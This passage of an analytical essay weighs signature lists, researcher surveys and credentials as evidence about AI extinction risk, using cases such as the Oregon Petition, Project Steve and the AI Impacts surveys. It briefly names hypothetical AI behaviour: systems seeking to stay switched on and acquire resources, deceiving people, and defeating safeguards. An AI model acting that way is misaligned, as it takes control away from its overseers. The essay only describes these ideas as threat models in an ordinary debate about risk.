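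Relativity had some eminent opponents, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate who debated Einstein in public in 1920. Jeroen van Dongen writes in *On Einstein's Opponents, and Other Crackpots* (2011) that the clamour in Germany contributed to the delay of Einstein's Nobel Prize for 1921, and to the committee's decision to honour his work on the photoelectric effect instead of relativity. Van Dongen was reviewing a book by the historian Milena Wazeck, who had worked through the opponents' papers. She found that their own theories ranged from mechanical models of the universe to occultism, and that they set these differences aside because they would look more credible together. In 1921 some of them founded an "Academy of Nations" to award one another prizes and honorary degrees. A year later, according to the Einstein Papers Project, Lenard's students handed out leaflets at the door of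 a scientific meeting in Leipzig, with nineteen signatures objecting to a plenary session on relativity. The signatories of such protests agreed that Einstein was wrong but often disagreed about what was right, and where their theories contradicted each other, at most one could be true.

Einstein may well have given his famous reply, that one author would have been enough, but nobody has traced it to him. Cuntz could find no primary source and cites Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, which came out in 1988, 57 years after the book Einstein was supposedly answering and 33 years after his death. A standard collection of Einstein's sayings also cites only Hawking.

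The episode is evidence against trusting lists, but not evidence that a field's consensus is unreliable. In 1931, someone who knew no physics would have been right about relativity if they believed what most physicists believed, and wrong if they counted the 121 names without asking how many were physicists or how many physicists were not on the list.

### "Objections to Astrology" and Carl Sagan's missing name

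The 1975 statement against astrology is the opposite case, because far fewer scientists signed it than agreed with it. That autumn *The Humanist*, an American magazine, published "Objections to Astrology", a one-page text signed by 186 scientists, 18 of them Nobel laureates. The signatories included Francis Crick, Linus Pauling, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the economist Paul Samuelson. The laureates were listed separately, and "Astrology", an editorial in the journal *Philosophy*, compared their list to the place reserved for the nobility among the marriage announcements in *The Times*.

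The organisers also asked the astronomer Carl Sagan to sign. He refused, although he thought astrology had no validity whatever. In a book two decades later, he explained that "the tone of the statement was authoritarian" (quoted in Loxton, 2015, *Carl Sagan and the Dangers of Skepticism*). He would have signed a text "describing and refuting the principal tenets of astrological belief", which he thought would have persuaded more people.

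The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend criticised the statement much more rudely in *The Strange Case of Astrology* (1978). He asked "why 186 signatures if one has arguments?" and reported that some of the laureates declined BBC interviews because they had never studied astrology. He compared the statement unfavourably with the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a fifteenth-century handbook on witchcraft, whose authors at least knew their opponents' position and argued against it.

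Feyerabend's question was a good one, but he was unfair to the organisers, who had printed two articles of argument after the signatures. In one of them, the astronomer Bart Bok considered whether the planets could affect a newborn child through gravity or radiation, and ruled out both. Feyerabend replied that the planets influence solar activity, which affects life on Earth, and that oysters can sense faint tides even in an inland tank. None of this supports horoscopes, which predict particular events in a particular person's life. But he was right that a laureate who had never looked into astrology added little to Bok's reasoning by signing. The editorial in *Philosophy* also pointed out that a page of assertion followed by columns of names is bound to look dogmatic, even when it criticises other people's "unquestioning acceptance" of astrologers.

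Sagan had no doubts about the conclusion, though his name was absent, and it would have been just as mistaken to read doubt into the absence of the thousands of astronomers whom nobody asked. The 186 names greatly understated scientists' agreement about astrology, whereas the 121 names of 1931 made the opposition to relativity look stronger than it was. A reader could not have told the two cases apart by the length of the lists.

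### The Oregon Petition

The Oregon Petition, the most famous list on climate change, is far longer than either. Arthur Robinson, a chemist who runs the small Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, began circulating it in 1998. It denies there is convincing evidence that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic heating, and urges the US government to reject the Kyoto agreement on emissions. By the organisers' count, 31,487 Americans have signed it, including 9,029 with doctorates.

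Signatories needed a bachelor's degree or higher in a scientific field, and the organisers counted engineering, medicine and veterinary science as scientific fields. Their breakdown lists about 10,100 signatories trained in engineering or general science, about 3,000 in medicine and 39 in climatology, which is one climatologist for every 800 names.

Using US Department of Education figures, critics of the petition calculated that about 10.6 million people had met this low bar by earning degrees in the eligible fields since 1971. The signatories are 0.3% of them, or about one in 340. Most of the other 99.7% probably never saw the petition, so their absence doesn't show that they disagreed. But an organiser could assemble the whole list by finding only one willing person among every 340 graduates, and most opinions about the climate have at least that much support.

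The way Robinson asked for signatures may also have helped. The first mailing came with a letter from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and an article laid out like a paper in the Academy's journal. The Academy publicly dissociated itself from both. Reporters at *Scientific American* later followed up a random sample of 30 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject, and identified 26. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six would no longer sign it, three didn't remember it, one had died and five never answered. From this the magazine made a crude estimate that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition, a respectable number but far smaller than the total of 31,487 signatories.

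### The Darwin list and the scientists named Steve

The Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank, has kept a list called "A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism" since 2001. The signatories, who have advanced degrees, say they are "skeptical of claims for the ability of random mutation and natural selection" to explain the complexity of life, and ask for careful examination of the evidence. The list passed 1,000 names in February 2019. The journalist Lindsay Elizabeth (2019), in *1,000 Scientists Publicly Sign 'Dissent From Darwinism' Statement*, took this as a sign of "an increased consensus among the scientific community".

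A running total of signatures almost always rises, even when the share of scientists who agree is falling, so the list's growth didn't show that agreement was growing. The total was also tiny compared with the number of people who could have signed. The list took eighteen years to reach 1,000 signatures, while American universities award roughly 40,000 doctorates in science and engineering a year, or about 1,000 every nine days.

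The text is also milder than its reputation. Science Meets Religion (2023), a website about science and faith, points out that it does not address the age of the Earth or the common ancestry of living things, and that few if any of the signatories are likely to reject these. Opponents of the list have missed this too. *Project Steve*, in The Science Creative Quarterly, summarises the signatories as people who "think evolution isn't true", but they did not sign a statement claiming that.

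The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, answered with a joke that makes a serious statistical point. In February 2003 it published a 90-word statement supporting evolution, signed by 220 scientists named Steve. Mirsky reported from the launch in *Bringing in the Steves* that Stephens, Stefans and Stephanies could also sign. The name honours the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had died the year before. The organisers said they did not want anyone to think that the longer list wins.

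About 1% of Americans have a name like Steve, so each Steve on the list represents roughly a hundred scientists, and the original 220 represent about 22,000. The thousandth Steve signed in time for a scientific meeting in February 2009. Mirsky's *Count On Steves to Defend Darwin* estimated that the Steves then represented about 100,000 scientists. A fair comparison counts only the Steves on each side. If 1% of the Discovery Institute's 1,000 signatories are Steves, its list has about 10, compared with 1,000 on the other list.

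The ratio of a hundred to one is rough, because Steve was a popular boys' name in the mid-twentieth century and older male scientists are probably over-represented among signatories. If 2% of eligible scientists are Steves, the thousand signatories represent 50,000 scientists, and the ratio falls to fifty to one. If the Center also recruited twice as effectively as the Discovery Institute, it falls to twenty-five to one. No plausible correction brings it close to one to one.

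But the list of Steves doesn't show what share of all scientists accept evolution, because nobody counted the Steves who saw the statement and refused to sign. The two texts also don't strictly contradict each other. The Center's statement describes natural selection as a major mechanism of evolution, and a biologist who agrees but thinks chance and other processes also matter a great deal could honestly sign both lists.

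### Five signatures out of a hundred

In the running example, where experts sign with probability 0.3 if the danger is serious and 0.1 if it is not, five independent signatures raised the reader's probability of serious danger from 10% to 96%. Now suppose the reader learns that the organisers asked 100 of these experts. About 30 should have signed if the danger is serious, and about 10 if it is not. Five is fewer than either number, but it is much more surprising if the danger is serious.

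Each signature still triples the odds of serious danger, but each refusal multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, which is about 0.78. One refusal is therefore weak evidence, and it takes between four and five to cancel a signature. But here there are 95, and the likelihood ratio for the whole result is

3⁵ × (7 ÷ 9)⁹⁵, or about 1 in 96 million.

The five names haven't changed, and they now belong to strong evidence against the claim they were supposed to support.

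| People asked | People who signed | Probability of serious danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 96% |
| 10 | 5 | 88% |
| 20 | 5 | 38% |
| 27 | 5 | just under 10% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 5 | about one in 870 million |

An organiser who wants five names can keep asking until five people agree. On these figures, that takes about 17 requests on average if the danger is serious and about 50 if it is not. The public sees five names either way and doesn't learn the only informative number, which is how many people the organiser asked.

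The last row of the table is only illustrative, because it assumes that the 95 people refused independently and that the reader knows how readily experts sign. If the invitation went to the 95 people's spam folders, their silence is not evidence. Suppose instead that experts rarely sign, with a probability of 0.05 if the danger is serious and 0.01 if it is not. Five signatures out of 100 is then the number to expect if the danger is serious, and the reader's estimate rises from 10% to 87%. The same five signatures can therefore raise or lower the estimate, so knowing how many people were asked is of little use without some idea of why people sign or don't.

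### Why names and beliefs come apart

Organisers tend to start with people they know and expect to agree. If they invite 100 sympathetic experts and 90 sign, even a published response rate of 90% would mainly show that the organisers had judged those experts' views correctly. The relevant denominator is everyone with similar expertise whom they could have asked. An open web form removes this bias but introduces another, because the people who find it are mostly those who follow the campaign. The 1931 book avoided the problem of invitations because it listed opponents whether or not they had contributed.

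People also sign texts that they only partly agree with. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and wrote on his blog within days that he did not think AI threatened humanity with extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and had taken the sentence to mean that the risk deserved serious attention. Anyone using the list to count people who believed AI threatened extinction would have included him. His mistake was easy to make, because organisers who want a long list have good reason to keep the text short and general, since every added claim gives somebody a reason to refuse. A longer text would have attracted fewer names but revealed more about what each signatory believed.

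An expert's refusal to sign is fairly informative when signing is easy and carries little risk, but when signing could damage a career, most people will stay quiet whatever they believe. Suppose an expert would sign with probability 0.05 if the danger is real and 0.005 if it is not. A signature is then strong evidence, multiplying the odds that the danger is real by 10, while silence multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.95. An outsider should therefore infer very little from the absence of an employee whose company disapproves of the statement, and rather more from the absence of a tenured professor who was personally invited and often signs such letters.

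Other people stay off a list for reasons unrelated to the danger. They may never have heard of the list, or they may refuse on principle to sign anything outside their own research. Some dislike the tone, as Sagan did, and some dislike the other signatories. A computer scientist who wanted superintelligence banned might still not want to sign alongside Steve Bannon. Others believe the factual claim but reject the proposal attached to it, which must have been common with the pause letter, since it combined a warning with a specific demand.

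Silence can also conceal disagreement. Feyerabend suspected that scientists often appear unanimous because dissenters keep quiet to protect the reputation of science. If he was right, the absence of a rival list proves little about how many people would have signed one. Yann LeCun's absence from the AI warnings is informative because he has often said publicly why he disagrees. Sagan's name is missing from a different list, and only his statements elsewhere show that he accepted its claim.

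### Denominators for the AI lists

None of the main AI statements gives the size of the pool its signatories came from, so outsiders have to guess it. This is fairly easy for the counter-letter from BCS, which has about 70,000 members. The letter's 1,370 signatures would be about 2% of that membership, although non-members could also sign. More than 20,000 people publish at the leading AI conferences in a year, so the 400 or so signatories of the October 2026 call for an oversight body are also about 2% of a plausible pool. About 98% of each pool is missing from the list, and these percentages can't show which group is closer to the typical opinion in its field.

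When anyone can sign a list, the pool of possible signatories is more or less everyone with an internet connection. The superintelligence statement has 134,015 names, about one for every 40,000 of those people. That number is nearly useless as a measure of expert opinion. It is better evidence that many people feel strongly enough to add their names, which is what campaigners care about.

*Pacing the Frontier* has a clearer pool of potential signatories, because those who signed work for a handful of companies. If 20,000 employees could have signed, the 1,171 who did make up about 6%. If the pool is instead 5,000 researchers who work on the most advanced models, and most of the signatories are among them, the share is more than 20%. Both pool sizes are invented, and only the companies could supply real ones. Even 20% would be a striking result for a voluntary public statement, though the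 views of the other four-fifths would remain unknown. Because Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text, their employees took little risk in signing, so a decision not to sign is slightly more informative there than at a company that had said nothing.

The missing denominator matters least when the pool is small and a reader can name everyone in it. Of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement and LeCun, whose reasons for dissenting are on public record, did not. In one respect this is more informative than a list of 30,000 names from an unknown pool, because the proportion who signed is known, but the sample is only three people. Campaigners on either side can also usually find some group of eminent people in which most support their position, if they may choose the group after seeing who signed. The list of scientists named Steve was useful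 because the organisers had settled on the name before anyone signed. Surveys apply the same principle more thoroughly by fixing the list of people first and then asking all of them for their views.

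## What surveys of AI researchers find

The longest-running surveys of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has asked people who publish at the leading AI conferences four times since 2016 when machines will match human abilities and how well or badly that will turn out. The newest results, from a 2024 survey, appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

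In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) reports that over half of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% risk that AI will wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander cites the survey as evidence against the theory that companies talk up the danger for commercial reasons, since most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. He guesses that the figures would be higher today.

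If more than half of a group answers 10% or more, the median answer (the middle one when the answers are ranked) is at least 10%. The median in the earlier surveys was usually 5%.

| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | authors at two conferences | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | authors at two conferences | 738 | 5% on two questions, 10% on a third |
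| 2023 | authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | 5% on three questions, 10% on a fourth |
| 2024 | authors at leading AI venues | 1,580 | at least 10% on the question Alexander cites |

### The questions about extinction

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from one survey to the next. The 2023 survey, the largest of the four, included two kinds of question about extinction (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In the first, every respondent imagined a world where machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

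The second kind of question was directly about the probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Each respondent received one of three versions at random. In the first, the cause was "future AI advances"; in the second, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems"; and the third was the same as the first but with a 100-year time limit.

| Subject of the question in 2023 | Median | Mean |
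|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| Loss of control over AI causing it | 10% | 19% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the same study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave an answer of at least 10%.

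Because of the random assignment, only about a quarter of respondents saw the version with the 100-year limit. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace replies to the survey's critics, reports that 97% of respondents answered the question about long-run outcomes and 95% answered one of the three direct versions. Some critics had wrongly concluded that most people skipped the subject.

The table also shows why the 2024 result is not clear evidence of growing alarm. One version of the question already had a median of 10% in 2022 and 2023, and Alexander does not say which version his figure comes from. Support for more safety research has also hardly changed since 2023, when 70% of respondents favored it.

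### The people who did not answer

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone who had published at the six venues and whose address it could find. About 15% responded, compared with 17% in 2022 and 21% in 2016. If people who worry about AI are more likely to respond, the results overstate the level of worry in the field.

AI Impacts took several steps to limit this bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the final page, so few can have quit because of the later questions.

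Researchers who work on AI safety were probably more likely than others to respond. Some wrote in to make sure their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, so safety researchers were probably at most roughly a tenth of the sample. If everyone in that 10.3% had given an answer of 10% or more, and AI Impacts had removed them all, between 31% and 45% of the remaining respondents would still have given such answers.

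Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate makes researchers look slightly less worried than they are.

These checks cannot show what the people who ignored the email think, but the effect of a given response bias can be calculated. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share of the field would be between 23% and 34%. Even if they were four times as likely, it would be between 13% and 21%, which is still a substantial minority.

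Grace's best evidence against such a bias comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction, and their median was 5%, the same as the whole sample's.

The same result makes the survey weaker evidence about AI itself. The "very little" group included people who could not remember ever thinking about the subject, and whose answers were therefore quick impressions. This means that not all 2,778 answers are the considered judgements that premise 2 of the counting argument requires. The overall result does not depend on the quick impressions, however, because respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

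Critics have also suspected that AI Impacts shapes its results to please its funders. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. This reply is reasonable, and the survey is easier to check than most because it used random assignment and published its questions.

### One median and two headlines

Gizmodo reported the 2023 results under the headline *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. The article gave 5% as the chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but that figure was the median for a different question. The median for the question about loss of control was 10%. The article also left out disempowerment, which the question had included alongside extinction.

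Grace accepts this last point as a limitation of the survey. She wanted to include futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived, but nobody can tell how much of each answer referred to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she thinks the share for extinction itself may be low.

Other coverage of the same survey was reassuring. Breezy Scroll reported the view of Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, that there was no need to panic yet. The finding that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones could also have supported a reassuring headline. But Sandkühler and colleagues found that 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one.

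The two kinds of headline are about different questions. A 5% chance means that extinction probably won't happen, but it is an enormous risk when deciding whether to take precautions. No regulator would license an aircraft with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing. Grace said that "this general belief in a non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact figure.

A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14.3%, close to the actual results for extinction within 100 years. Only two of the ten gave the answer that a headline would attribute to "researchers", while two put the risk at zero and one thinks extinction is more likely than not.

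A mean far above the median therefore suggests division but does not prove it. If nine researchers answer 5% and the tenth answers 99%, the median is again 5% and the mean is 14.4%, although nine of them agree exactly. The two cases differ in the share answering 10% or more, which is four in ten in the first group and one in ten in the second. In the real survey that share was between 38% and 51%, so the high mean did not come from a few extreme answers.

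### How wording moves the answers

The 10% median for loss of control is odd. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the general category includes it. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave higher answers in both 2022 and 2023, probably because naming a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

The difference between the medians also exaggerates the effect of the wording, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49% of a group answers 10% or more, and most of the others who see some risk answer 5%, the median is 5%. If two more people in every hundred move up to 10%, the median doubles. The means for the two questions, 16% and 19%, better show how much the wording mattered.

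Question wording mattered much more when AI Impacts asked about dates. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were responding partly to what the question brought to mind.

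Some critics suspect that people write "5%" when they just mean "very unlikely". In a 2023 study that Grace discusses, Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of rare events, such as death by lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given in the usual format.

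Grace replies that someone who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or far more, and it would be strange if these answers were sincere while the 5% answers stood for tiny probabilities. She also notes that people who have thought longest about the subject don't give lower numbers. Her reply deals well with the idea that 5% is a rounding error, but less well with the possibility that both formats influence people, with a percentage scale drawing answers up and a list of rare accidents drawing them down. In that case many respondents would have no definite probability in mind, only a sense that the danger is real.

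Torres objected more broadly that surveys of AI experts have a poor record of predicting the technology. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that researchers are not experts in forecasting. In the *FAQ*, Grace argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own.

### Whom to ask

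A survey has a known denominator, but its results can depend on which experts are chosen. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the answers of four groups who were asked the same questions in 2012 and 2013. Participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave an average probability of 24% to an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level machines. The average was 8% among the most-cited AI researchers and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. A campaigner on either side could have cited just one of these groups and truthfully called it "a survey of AI experts".

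The same caution applies to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). Researchers from the university and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts from industry, universities, government and the wider community, and reported that AI severely threatens national security, finance and the information technology sector. The participants were experts on AI risk, so they know more about the subject than the average conference author, but many of them presumably chose the field because they were already worried.

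AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who has published at certain venues, but this means most of the people it reaches build AI systems rather than study their dangers.

### Whether to slow down

Surveys are less consistent about what AI researchers want than about what they fear. In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, and 38% chose a faster one.

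O'Donovan and colleagues ran another survey, in which four in ten AI researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said that it should (Tech Brew, 2025). It had over 4,200 respondents, more than any AI Impacts survey, but only 4% of the people contacted took part. Grace criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for not reporting any effort to measure the resulting bias.

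*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The apparent change from 2023 is remarkable, but the questions were different. A researcher could oppose building AI "as quickly as possible" and still be content with the current pace. "Slowing or stopping" also combines a policy that would allow more time for testing with one that would close down the main work of several large companies. The three results are consistent with growing support for restraint, but they can't show how much it has grown.

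### Why the experts disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) to find out why opinions differ so much. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control.

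Many of the experts surveyed did not know basic AI safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The experts least familiar with such concepts were also the least worried.

One explanation is that unworried experts haven't encountered the arguments, and that some of them would change their minds if they did. Field leans toward this view and recommends that people who want to explain AI safety begin with its basic concepts.

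The other explanation is self-selection, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers are worried, and 60% of them go on to study AI safety, compared with 10% of the other 70. Then 18 of the 25 who study it are worried (72%), compared with 12 of the 75 who don't (16%). Familiarity and worry are strongly correlated here even though studying changed nobody's mind. Similarly, people who know a lot about astrology are more likely than average to believe in it.

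Field surveyed people only once, so the results fit both explanations. To tell them apart, someone could give the arguments to a random half of a group of unworried experts and see whether their answers changed. Another method is to question the same people again some years later, which could show whether worry or familiarity usually comes first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers that included some who had already answered in 2016, apparently the first time anyone had done this for forecasts about AI.

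The AI Impacts results count against a strong form of either explanation. Both predict that people who have hardly thought about the subject will be much less worried than the rest, but that group's median was the same 5%. The comparison isn't perfect, since a person can think about the social effects of AI for years without learning the safety field's vocabulary, or understand instrumental convergence without knowing the name. Ignorance also can't explain the best-known disagreement, since LeCun has heard Hinton's and Bengio's arguments many times and still rejects them.

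### Surveys beside the signature lists

The surveys show that concern about AI is far more common among researchers than the signature lists can establish. The October 2026 letter doesn't show what the researchers who didn't sign it believed. AI Impacts didn't choose the respondents to the 2023 survey for their opinions, and at least 38% of them put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10% or more. That is over a thousand people, about three times the number who signed the extinction statement on the day of its release.

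This counts against Parmar's claim that the technology community doesn't believe in the danger. Grace thinks correcting claims like his is one of the main uses of the surveys, because people had often said that nobody working in AI was worried. If that had been true, the public would have had a good reason to relax.

But most respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and more of them wanted faster progress than slower, so the surveys do not show that the field expects a catastrophe. Many researchers also doubted the basic arguments, at least in the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that half of the respondents in 2016 thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", a rapid runaway improvement of AI by AI, was unlikely to be broadly correct. Only 29% thought it was likely to be.

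A list of signatories cannot show this range of opinion, but a survey records 2% and 60% as two different answers.

Surveys still don't remove the problem of independence. Respondents who read the same papers can make the same mistake. When AI Impacts increased its sample from 352 people to 2,778, it measured opinion in the field more precisely but gained no new evidence about whether that opinion is right. Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates, and thinks they are a reason for urgent and more dedicated analysis of the danger more than for action based on the exact figures. Her advice matches the weak conclusion of the counting argument, that the danger deserves serious study.

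## What a credential does and does not establish

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear such a number from someone with Hubinger's title think it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed AI causing an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. The science writer Philip Ball complained in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the press had hardly examined where such claims came from, because journalists assumed the people who make a technology must know best.

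That assumption is close to premise 3 of the counting argument, which is that the signatories' expertise covers the claim in the statement.

### Building a system and predicting its effects

Forecasting extinction requires much more than knowing how AI works. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) distinguishes four predictions: that AI will have dangerous capabilities by 2030, that companies will deploy systems with those capabilities, that the systems will defeat the safeguards, and that they will then eliminate humanity. Each prediction needs its own argument. A credential in machine learning covers the capabilities well and the safeguards partly, but it has little to do with how governments, armies and hospitals would respond to an attack.

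The steps may also be linked, so multiplying their estimated probabilities can give the wrong answer. Suppose three steps each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If one hidden factor, such as how easily AI systems can deceive people, determines whether all three happen or none do, the chance is 50%. An engineer who knew the exact probability of each step could still be wrong about the combined probability by a factor of four.

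Hinton's best-known failed prediction depended on how hospitals work as well as on neural networks, and his credential covered only the networks. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. The networks improved quickly, as he expected, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also talk to patients, advise surgeons and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. In 2025 he said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

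### Two kinds of expertise

In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise, an idea they developed in their book *Rethinking Expertise*. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise can't, but have spent long enough among those who do to discuss the work fluently and follow the field's disputes.

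Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, tested the idea on himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered a set of questions about the field, and nine other specialists tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins. He could evidently follow an argument about a detector even though he could not have built one. A philosopher or journalist who has spent years among AI researchers may therefore judge their arguments better than a list of degrees suggests.

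Some contributory experts have no credentials. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists at first expected restrictions on sheep sales to last about three weeks, because they relied on knowledge of a different soil. The hills' acid peat kept the caesium available to the grass, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. When scientists fenced sheep into plots for an experiment, local farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when confined, which would spoil the results. Collins and Evans count the farmers as experts on their own land and flocks, although no institution had certified them.

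Nobody has contributory expertise in AI catastrophe as a whole, since nobody has ever caused or dealt with one. There are contributory experts on parts of it, including training models, breaking into computers, controlling dangerous pathogens and negotiating treaties. This gives some support to a mixed list of signatories like the one on the superintelligence statement. A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff knows a lot about how armed forces adopt new weapons, and most computer scientists don't. His signature supports premise 3 if he signed because of what he knows about armies, but supports it much less if he signed because computer scientists had alarmed him.

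### Linus Pauling and epistemic trespassing

In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gave the name "epistemic trespassing" to a common failing, in which people who are competent in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who also signed the 1975 statement against astrology.

Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and the Peace Prize in 1962. In 1970 he published *Vitamin C and the Common Cold*, which recommended a gram or more of the vitamin a day, many times the official allowance. Later trials with over 11,000 participants found that regular doses do not prevent colds in the general population, though they shorten them by about 8% in adults. In a few small trials on people under severe physical strain, such as marathon runners, the vitamin roughly halved the number of colds. Pauling was therefore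 right that vitamin C had some effect, but he overestimated the benefit and was wrong that it would prevent colds in most people.

In 1976 Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C had lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from hospital records. Such a comparison can mislead if the treated patients were healthier to begin with, or if doctors judged them terminal at an earlier stage. The Mayo Clinic later ran two randomized trials, and neither found any benefit. Pauling knew the chemistry of vitamin C better than almost any doctor, but the dispute was over how to run a clinical trial.

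Ballantyne also discusses "hybridised" questions, which belong to several fields at once. Even the best-qualified person is trespassing in some field when answering such a question, and so should usually be less confident. AI catastrophe is a question of this type. A computer scientist who predicts the collapse of governments is trespassing, and so is an economist who dismisses the danger without knowing how developers train the models.

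A person distinguished in one field can contribute to another without claiming expertise in it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety in September 2026. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained that he agreed "not because I am an expert" but because he didn't know how worried he should be and wanted more people to think about it. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had given up mathematical research just after winning the same medal. Their training in careful reasoning may well be useful to the field, but a Fields Medal is not evidence about how likely extinction is, and Gowers did not present his as such.

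### When experience produces good judgement

Long experience improves judgement in some occupations but hardly at all in others. The psychologist James Shanteau found in 1992 that weather forecasters, chess masters, astronomers and livestock judges performed well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts performed badly. He attributed the difference mainly to the tasks. Experts did well where similar problems recurred, where they could break a problem into parts, and where they soon found out whether they had been right. They did badly on one-off problems and when predicting human behaviour. This helps explain the poor results for experts that Mizrahi relies on, since many of those results came from jobs with these difficulties.

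Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in 2009, after years of disagreement. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made excellent decisions in seconds. They agreed that people should trust an expert's intuition only when the surroundings are regular enough to contain reliable clues and the expert has had a long time to learn those clues, with prompt and clear feedback. They added that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

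| | Tomorrow's weather | Next year's AI capabilities | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | thousands | dozens of new models | none |
| Regular surroundings | mostly | trends lasting years, with surprises | unknown |
| Feedback | next day | within months | possibly too late to use |

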